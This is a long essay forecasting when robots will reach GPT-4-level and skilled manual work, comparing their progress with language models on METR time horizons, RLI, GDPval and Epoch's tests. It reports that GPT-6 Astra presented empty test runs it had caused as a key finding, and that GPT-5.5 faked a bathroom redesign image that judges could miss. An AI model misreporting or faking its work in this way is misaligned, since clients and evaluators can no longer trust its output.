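Household tasks tend to involve more steps than factory tasks. The most striking long sequence so far is in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, where a humanoid unloads a dishwasher, walks across a full-sized kitchen, stacks the dishes in cabinets, then reloads the machine and starts it. The run takes four minutes and 61 actions, with no resets or human help. When both hands are full, it nudges a drawer shut with its hip and uses a foot to raise the dishwasher door. Walking while handling objects is hard because lifting something changes the robot's balance and each step changes what it can reach.

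Figure gives no success rate, so the robot might manage this nine times in ten or one time in ten. Rivière and Denain also note that Figure's dishwasher robot had handled only larger items, not forks and knives, and that Figure had not shown that it could work in a different kitchen.

Physical Intelligence's robots have done other parts of the job, including scrubbing a greasy pan, wiping counters and putting things away in cabinets, in some cases in homes that were not in their training data. In March 2026, the company announced a memory system that lets its models carry out tasks longer than ten minutes, which a robot would need to clean a whole kitchen. By February, no robot had done the dishes, wiped the counters and put things away in one job.

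Cooking adds the problem that many mistakes can't be undone. Robots have made an omelet and a peanut butter sandwich. A system called Zippy grills meat for professional chefs at about 60% of human speed, after people have peeled and cut the ingredients. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 gets further on unfamiliar tasks but needs a lot of direction. Levine says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* that the model can't make toast from a single request, but can if someone walks it through the steps.

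The wording of the instructions also makes a big difference, as it did with early chatbots. One of Levine's colleagues recalled that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that the rate rose to 95% after the team spent half an hour refining its explanation of the task. A low success rate therefore sometimes reflects the instructions more than the robot's skill, but people may not want to spend half an hour explaining a household task.

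The evidence is thinnest for furniture assembly. The best robot that Rivière and Denain found, at the University of California, Berkeley, held planks in place while a person drove the screws. It could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

### Benjie Holson's chores

Household robots have nonetheless done better than people who build them expected. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a contest of 15 chores as a better alternative to a Beijing robot competition that had featured kickboxing. The chores ranged from opening a door with a round knob to peeling an orange by hand.

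In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson explained why existing methods would not be enough. Engineers were teaching robots by teleoperating them through the same short activity hundreds of times. The operators couldn't feel forces through the robot, had little control over its fingers and worked to a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimeters. These limits don't matter much for folding a towel, but a robot has to press a knife with the right force to spread peanut butter, and a lock leaves almost no room for error. Holson guessed that robots were 3 to 10 years from being able to hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out.

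Physical Intelligence tried the tasks that autumn with a version of its π0.6 model. In December it reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that it had solved the hardest task in three of the five categories and the second-hardest in the other two. The company had collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks. Scientific American counted 11 of the 15 as complete. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and was especially surprised that the robots had no force sensors. They apparently judged force from wrist cameras, which showed how the rubber fingers, the knife and the bread bent.

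The rules for these wins were lenient. A winner needed only one uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. On average, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the task. They couldn't physically do two of the hardest tasks, because their gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

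The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model, with no pretraining on robot data, on the same tasks. That model never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. This is good evidence that π0.6 had learned something general about handling objects, though it still needed several hours of practice for each chore.

Holson then set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include separating an egg yolk using the shell, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet, helping a person carry a coffee table through a door, and getting into a car and buckling up. Many need speed or strength as well as care, unlike most of the first set. Holson says current robots have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

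The harder set still appears to have no winners. Holson's page listed none in August 2026. It also listed three of the original tasks as unclaimed, along with the strict version of a fourth, which requires the robot to use a key with only one hand. One of the three is peeling an orange without a tool, although Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a Chinese company's robot has done it.

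### Faster than Usain Bolt

The Beijing games that disappointed Holson returned in August 2026 with more than 2,000 humanoids. At the previous games, many teams had been happy to finish a race. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) reports that this time a robot called Tiangong ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, and another robot beat the human record for 1,500 meters by more than a minute. The winning high jump rose from 0.95 meters to 3.4 meters in a year.

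Stopping was harder. On the first day, two record-breaking sprinters ran into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) notes that robots at the games also struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. At least one of Holson's new challenges is therefore hard for more than one team.

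Robots probably improve faster at running than at chores because a track is flat and predictable, and a runner has to touch only the ground. Rivière and Denain similarly argue that navigation is easier than handling objects, because a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimeters off course without trouble while a robot reaching for a glass cannot, and because engineers can simulate movement across a floor more accurately than contact with objects. Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, argues that the non-sporting events are the true test of usefulness, and that the hardest part is for a robot to recognize that something has gone wrong and work out what to do next.

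Few humanoids work in factories. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Gasgoo. About a third went into entertainment and performance, and another 27% into research and data collection. Only 12.8% went into manufacturing and 4.9% into warehousing and logistics, together about 3,900 robots. By comparison, some five million robots of all kinds work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

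The small number partly reflects what the robots can't do. Wang Xingxing has acknowledged that Unitree's factory robots are limited to simple assembly, and executives quoted in bdnews24's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that humanoids still struggle when work departs from a programmed routine. The number also reflects competition from fixed arms and wheeled robots, which usually suit industrial tasks better than legged robots do. Humanoid sales are therefore a poor guide to how good robot foundation models have become.

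### Are they at GPT-4 level yet?

The best robots of 2026 are at least as unreliable as GPT-4. They fall short of it mainly in breadth, because most of their successes depend on training for the particular task, whereas GPT-4 could write a sonnet without extra training for it. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each of its jobs, and Physical Intelligence needed up to nine hours for most of Holson's chores.

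Robots can attempt some tasks without such training. π0.7 can follow spoken coaching through an unfamiliar job, and GEN-1.5 can copy short actions from a single demonstration a little more than half the time. These are probably the closest robots come to GPT-4's ability to attempt a wide range of tasks, but a person still has to supply the plan or the example, whereas GPT-4 could write a whole essay from a one-sentence request.

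Performance in unfamiliar places is uneven too. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never been in, and π0.5 tidied bedrooms in homes that were new to it, though often not on the first try. For most of the other household tasks, Rivière and Denain found essentially no tests of transfer. Robots fail at household tasks in general about 88% of the time, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). GPT-4 made plenty of mistakes, but it would have been much less useful if it had failed that often.

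On this evidence, robots have reached something like GPT-4 level in laundry and tidying but not in manual work as a whole. Figure's package sorter is close to human-level performance on one task, the easiest of the three finishing lines. For the other two, an occupation and most physical work, a forecast that starts in December 2026 has to include the time to reach GPT-4 level as well as the time from there to skilled work.

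## How long did language models take to get from GPT-4 to skilled work?

Language models have already made part of the progress from GPT-4 to skilled work, and researchers have measured it best in software. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. Just under three years later, the best models could complete about half of those that take a full working day. These figures come from METR, which times people and models on the same tasks.

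### How the time horizon works

A model's score on an ordinary test, like a robot's success rate, doesn't show how hard the tasks were. A score of 60% could mean 60% of easy tasks or of very hard ones. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

METR's researchers began with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the one shell script out of four file names, took a person a few seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Researchers estimated the times for the other tasks.

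Each model then attempted every task about eight times. It worked as an agent, which means that it could run commands, read the results and try something else. A program scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β (log₂ h − log₂ t).

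Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, x is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a follow-up from July 2025, puts the average β at roughly 0.6, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Raising the success rate from 50% (even odds) to 80% (odds of four to one) therefore takes about 2.3 halvings, which makes the task about five times shorter. Kwa and colleagues did find that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's first result for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo,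 2025).

Factories need success rates far above 80%. If the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of three or four minutes. The factor of 200 is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The 50% success rate also combines tasks that a model always fails with tasks that it fails only some of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. It therefore showed both of the failure patterns of the two household robots described earlier, which each scored 80%.

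The human in the comparison is skilled but new to the project. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer a working day might therefore take an insider half an hour to an hour and a half. But the professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer sets of tasks, so a 50% success rate is better than it sounds.

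### From minutes to a working week

The first four horizons in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that raised the number of tasks to 228. In March, METR corrected a fitting error that affected its measurements, so these values are approximate. The number for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
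|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

Eight hours is about seven doublings from 3.5 minutes. The best estimates passed eight hours in February 2026, 35 months after GPT-4, but the intervals for the two Claude models are wide enough that the true date could be some months earlier or later.

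The last row is less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR needed new tasks because the old ones were running out. It warns that measurements above 16 hours on the previous set are unreliable, and it had timed people on only 5 of that set's 31 longest tasks.

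If a working week means 40 hours and the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, models became able to do tasks that take a person a working day with 80% reliability around September 2026. That is three and a half years after GPT-4, and about half a year after they could do such tasks with 50% reliability.

Progress sped up. Over the whole period from 2019, METR's horizons doubled every 196 days, or between six and seven months. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, and for those released since 2024 it was 89. The November update gives a doubling time of about 110 days. Shorter periods have fewer models to fit, so the exact pace is hard to estimate. Using METR's older results, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every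 seven months from GPT-4 onwards, models would not have reached a horizon of one working day until the spring of 2027.

Even people who followed the trend closely expected slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached roughly 40 by September.

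ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that would shift the date of the working-day horizon by only about five months, which wouldn't change the overall picture much.

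The first three of the seven doublings from GPT-4's level to a working day may have been unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range. The later doublings can't have been easy for the same reason, and they came at least as fast. Still, nobody knows whether manual work has a similar easy stretch just above the level of today's robots.

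### From finishing a line to running a project

Programmers' tools changed over the same years. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the rest of a line or a short function as the programmer typed, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it. With GPT-4, a programmer could get a whole function by describing it in a chat window, but then had to paste the code into the project, run it and paste any error message back. In 2025, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code took over those steps, editing the files and running the tests themselves.

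By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could take on much larger pieces of work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written after heavy use of the model, reports that the model could choose and train other AI models, deploy and debug entire systems, and direct other agents. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI labs, and engineers there spend more of their time deciding what to build and checking the results.

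Better recovery from mistakes was a large part of the change. Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures. o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. These counts can't be compared directly because o1's failures were on harder tasks, but the drop in repeated mistakes is large. A robot that keeps pushing at a jammed drawer is making much the same kind of mistake.

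None of this amounts to full automation of a programmer's job. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged that it probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Models also do much worse in tests on real work at AI companies and research groups than they do on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally. In the three years after GPT-4, language models therefore reached skilled performance on self-contained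 tasks but remained well short of doing a whole job.

### A skill that started late

Robots lag behind language models, so it matters whether a lagging skill can follow the same curve. METR's July 2025 follow-up looked for evidence in nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. The main exception among office skills was using a computer by sight.

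OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use, tests models on tasks like editing a spreadsheet on an ordinary desktop. The model sees images of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. In March 2025, horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, or a minute or two. But they were growing at a similar rate, and METR put them about two years behind. That is the same gap expressed in time, since a factor of 40 to 100 is five or six doublings, which take about two years at four months each.

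Using a computer by sight is partly like robotics, since the model must find the right spot in an image and act on it accurately. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined. But inaccurate clicking probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because models were also far behind people on WebArena, a similar test that lets them read the structure of a web page as text.

Computer use has improved a lot since then. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs to produce finished documents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a newer test, taking about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

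Astra's 72.6% and the 72.36% that people scored on the original OSWorld come from different tests, so the match is a coincidence and isn't evidence that the model has drawn level with people.

A rougher check is to assume the gap has stayed constant. If software horizons have reached 40 hours and computer use is still 40 to 100 times behind, the computer-use horizon should be between 24 minutes and an hour. Astra succeeds at well over half of a set of tasks that each take it about 40 minutes. A person might need more or less time for them, so this doesn't give a horizon, but it would be surprising if the gap had grown much since 2025. Computer use has probably kept pace with software and may have gained on it.

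That is encouraging for robots. Kwa and colleagues found something similar within software. They rated the longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works or a mistake uses up a limited resource. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones.

METR is wary of relying too heavily on these results. Computer use was the only skill in its comparison with a very short horizon, so METR didn't know whether other lagging skills would catch up or stagnate. It also suspects that researchers build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is in general. Tesla's driving software, the comparison's only case of a machine moving through the physical world, had a doubling time of about 20 months.

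### Why software was a favorable case

Programmers had spent decades putting their work online before anyone trained a language model, so GPT-4's developers could draw on enormous amounts of public code, along with manuals and forum posts explaining what had gone wrong and how to fix it. No comparable record exists of how hands move when they solder a cable. Physical Intelligence collected 10,000 hours of teleoperation for π0, which is a lot for robotics, but one person with a full-time job would work that many hours in about five years.

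Code is also easy to check, because a developer can write tests that show within seconds whether a program works. This makes reinforcement learning practical. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. MIT Technology Review credits the method for much of the progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

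The same models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The best recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. So models are improving at this kind of work too, but METR has too few such tasks to estimate how quickly.

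Manual work falls somewhere in between. A camera can confirm that a package has its barcode facing down, but it is harder to confirm automatically that a towel is folded well enough for a hotel. Dyna's robots finished nearly every task but satisfied customers less often, so checking only whether a task was finished can overstate how well a robot works.

Retries also take far less time and labor in software. A full METR evaluation involves about a thousand attempts, many at tasks that would take a person hours, but they run in parallel and could in theory all finish in about a day. If an attempt goes wrong, the computer starts again from a clean copy. For robots, Arkhangelskiy calls for 600 pairs of trials to compare two models. At four minutes per trial, these would take a single arm 80 hours, plus the time for someone to put the objects back. Training by trial and error takes many more attempts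 than testing does.

Finally, better coding models help their developers build the next ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Some of the recent speed in METR's trend may therefore come from the coding skill it measures. Robots that get better at a physical task, such as folding towels, may collect useful data about that task, but they don't write the code for the next robots.

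## Why can a system do most of the steps and still not replace the worker?

A system that does each step well can still fail most whole jobs, because small failure rates compound over many steps. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then p^n. Figure's dishwasher run had 61 actions. At 95% per action, a robot would finish a run of that length about 4% of the time. At 99% it would finish about 54% of the time, and at 99.9% about 94%. To finish 99 runs out of 100, it could fail only about once in 6,000 actions.

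Progress on the steps may therefore make little difference to the robot's owner for years, then a lot of difference quite quickly. Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99.9% means cutting the failure rate by a factor of 50, which takes between five and six halvings. If engineers halved it every six months, the robot would go from almost never finishing the job to nearly always finishing it in just under three years. At one halving a year, that would take more than five years. The failure rate of Xiaomi's nut-loading robot halved more than twice in four months, but that was at a single station in one factory, which is much easier than improving every action in a kitchen.

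### Mistakes a robot can fix

The formula is too pessimistic about robots that notice a mistake and try again. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, fails beyond repair with probability q, and otherwise fails harmlessly, so that the robot can have another go. Errors that the robot doesn't notice count towards q, because it moves on and leaves them behind. If the robot keeps trying until it either succeeds or does permanent damage, the step succeeds with probability

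p / (p + q),

and raising that to the power n gives the chance of finishing the job.

| Success per attempt | Failure beyond repair per attempt | Success over 61 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% (every failure) | 4% |
| 95% | 0.5% (one failure in ten) | 73% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% (every failure) | 74% |
| 95% | 0.05% (one failure in a hundred) | 97% |

A robot that can fix nine out of ten mistakes finishes 73% of its runs instead of 4%, and needs only about 5% more attempts. But a robot that fumbles a tenth as often gains almost nothing if it breaks as many glasses, as the second and third rows show. For long chores, engineers may gain more by teaching a robot to notice and undo its errors than by perfecting its first attempts.

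The formula also gives every action the same chance of failure, while real failures probably cluster. A robot might never fail in half of all kitchens and fail at one action in ten in the other half. It would still average 95% success per action, but it would finish about half of its 61-action runs, nearly all of them in the kitchens where it never fails.

### Four tests of finished work

People can now test language models on whole pieces of work, and the results vary enormously. Epoch AI tests them on its own staff's work. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and had one attempt with no human help. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and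 Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In Hong's November round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, yet no model met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

A model can average 82% and still pass no tasks if passing requires meeting every requirement. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes the test understate how much work they can take over.

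Some of the failures were errors that the model didn't notice. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models. In the formula, this small setup mistake counts as a failure that the model couldn't recover from.

METR found a similar gap in software. Coding benchmarks usually run automatic tests to check whether a model's changes to a program work. METR found that maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, would reject about half of the changes that passed. Maintainers also have to read and extend the code later, so they may reject a change that works.

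The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents can do freelance work that a paying client would accept. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

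In October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Part of the improvement up to July came from better working conditions. Agents got up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate "critic" agent that checked the work against the client's brief and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and found that it improved the results. This is good evidence that noticing errors helps, though the center doesn't give a score without the critic.

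Models did much better on OpenAI's GDPval from the start. It covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US GDP, and its tasks require finished products such as a legal brief or a slide deck. Experienced professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's on nearly half of the tasks. A month later, the best agent scored 2.5% on RLI.

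More recent results come from GDPval-AA, a variant that ranks models against each other with Elo ratings. In August 2026, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 1,861, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The ratings don't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

### Why the tests disagree

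Much of the gap between GDPval and RLI comes from the kind of work. A GDPval task includes a clear request and the relevant files, and the output is usually a document, which language models are good at producing. In one RLI project, the agent has to rebuild a client's engagement ring as a 3D model with a different stone, and in another, animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company in time with a recorded voice. These projects require an agent to operate professional design software and judge the result by eye.

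A system's score also depends on who judges its work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and tuned it to match human evaluators' judgments of older models' work. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch the fake only by opening the 3D model. If AI judges miss the same problems as AI workers, automatic scores will tend to be too high for complicated work.

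Scores may also depend on which fields a benchmark covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark drops government and real estate and favors fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it but trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's work. Robots' scores on a test of "80% of tasks" could vary just as much with the choice of tasks and judges.

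### What a list of steps leaves out

A system that does most steps reliably can still fail a short job because it lacks one skill. If failures came mainly from the number of steps, success rates should fall as projects get longer. They do in software, which is why METR can measure a time horizon, but on RLI the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Models still couldn't do some fairly quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

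Missing context can also keep a system from replacing a worker. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails when AI could write them faster. Ho went through emails of the kind he had received, such as a follow-up to a conversation about a project. To reply, an AI system would have to know what the people had said to each other and what the sender wanted. A company could provide more of this context by recording every conversation in the office, but few employees would welcome that.

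Ho uses the same point against the idea that a machine able to do every one-second task could do every job. Whoever splits a job into tiny pieces has to supply each one with information about what was done in the others, and if the result is bad, it is hard to work out which piece caused the problem.

Context is a smaller problem for a robot at a packing station, because most of what it needs to know is in front of its cameras. It may be a bigger problem in a home, where no camera can show that an ugly mug was a present from someone's late father, or that the vacuuming has to wait because the baby has just fallen asleep.

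Workers also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. In the debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks restarting the factories might take decades because the workers knew which settings each machine needed. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

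Examples don't always convey unwritten standards, at least to current models. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its house style, and the model still produced a cluttered graphic where a human designer had made a clean one. The problem is probably worse in manual work, since few people can explain how hard to press on a screwdriver. Teleoperation helps because the operator can show the movement without explaining it. But it captures only the tasks somebody thought to record, which may not include checking whether the cable holder is empty.

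Rare problems add up even when each is negligible. Suppose a package-sorting robot can run into 200 kinds of trouble, each once in 10,000 packages. Together they stop it about once every 50 packages, and fixing ten of them prevents only 5% of the stops. At Figure's pace of one package every 2.9 seconds, the robot would encounter each kind about once every eight hours. A household robot that loads one dishwasher a day would encounter a one-in-10,000 problem about once every 27 years. Rare problems are therefore a bigger obstacle for robots, especially in homes, than for language models, which can be trained on online accounts of other people's unusual problems.

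Finally, somebody has to answer for mistakes and will want to check the work, which can easily use up the savings. RLI projects paid $600 on average, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each. If Fable 5 spent the whole budget, a client who tried it first and hired a freelancer whenever it failed would save money only if it succeeded on more than 25% of projects, and it fell short of that. At the same cost, Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate would save the client about $98 per project, but an hour or two of expert checking could cost that much.

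Manual jobs vary a lot in how hard the work is to check. Bad folding is easy to spot, as Levine argued, but wiring inside a finished wall is very hard to check. The need for someone to take responsibility for the work should therefore delay robots in laundry less than it delays language models, and delay robots in electrical work more.

### The last few percent

These causes all leave some work for a person, and in Cotra and Lee's discussion, Lee expects that to last. Lee predicts that specialized machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, will do 95% to 99% of a worker's job, and that companies will hire people for the remaining work and expand production. A simple robot that does 90% of a task is already cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, but a person still has to do the rest, such as setting a box of parts down next to it.

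Lee's argument is economically stronger than the small percentages suggest. A person who has to do 5% of each job can in principle cover 20 jobs, and one who has to do 1% can cover 100. Raising automation from 95% to 99% therefore multiplies output per worker by five. Automating the final 1% saves at most 1% of the original labor bill, and those tasks are probably the hardest to automate, so many employers would sensibly stop at 99%.

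However, covering the few percent of a job that a robot can't do can take more than a few percent of a person's working time. If 20 robots each need help 5% of the time, at random moments, a single attendant has no slack, and two or more robots will need help at once about a quarter of the time. A farm with one robot can't hire a mechanic for only the 1% of the time it needs one. People can help software from anywhere with an internet connection. Teleoperation lets them solve some robot problems remotely too, but not a broken motor at Lee's Chilean mine. Full automation is worth most where robots are few and far apart, which is also where developers will find it hardest to learn from failures.

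The main reply to Lee is that fewer tasks are left for people as machines become more general. With specialized machines, each leftover task needs its own engineering project, which may never pay for itself. A general robot can learn to carry a box of parts, Lee's own example of a task left for people, and then do it in thousands of workplaces. Cotra expects manual work to follow the same pattern as language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their training was so broad.

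RLI supports the reply. The best automation rate across 23 fields rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. The models were general ones that could also do a great deal of other work, so nobody had to build separate machines for rings and floor plans.

But some of the remaining steps look harder to automate. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, note that models can already do many parts of AI research, including programming and tuning. When Epoch tested whether models could discover a training method as good as a recent human one, their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Models seem to be improving more slowly at deciding what to try and judging whether it has worked than at the steps in between.

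Manual jobs require very different amounts of that kind of judgment. A packer needs relatively little, so a general robot could plausibly take over most of the remaining work in packing. An electrician looking for a fault in an old house needs a lot. Many jobs also mix physical work with paperwork and conversation. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, points out that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs, so even an excellent language model leaves much of the work undone. A robot that could also order supplies and talk to customers would leave less undone than a language model or a robot that does only physical work.

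Lee accepts part of this. If companies start using humanoids for a growing share of jobs, Lee could see that share reaching 100% "after a decade or so". That decade would begin only once the robots were good enough to drop into ordinary workplaces.

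## Do self-driving cars point to a longer wait?

Self-driving cars are the main reason to expect robots to take longer than language models did. A self-driving car is a robot, and Google's gave convincing demonstrations years before it could work without a driver. In his interview with Levine, Patel recalled watching one of these cars make a trip to Taco Bell when he was a teenager. He asked whether household robots would likewise give an impressive demonstration in five years, then take another ten to work in practice.

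### From Taco Bell to half a million rides a week

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and later made it a separate company, Waymo. In the table below, the entry for the first million driverless miles comes from Waymo's (2023) announcement, and the ride counts come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and the investment research site Sacra.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts its project |
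| March 2012 | A Google car takes a legally blind man to Taco Bell on a prepared route |
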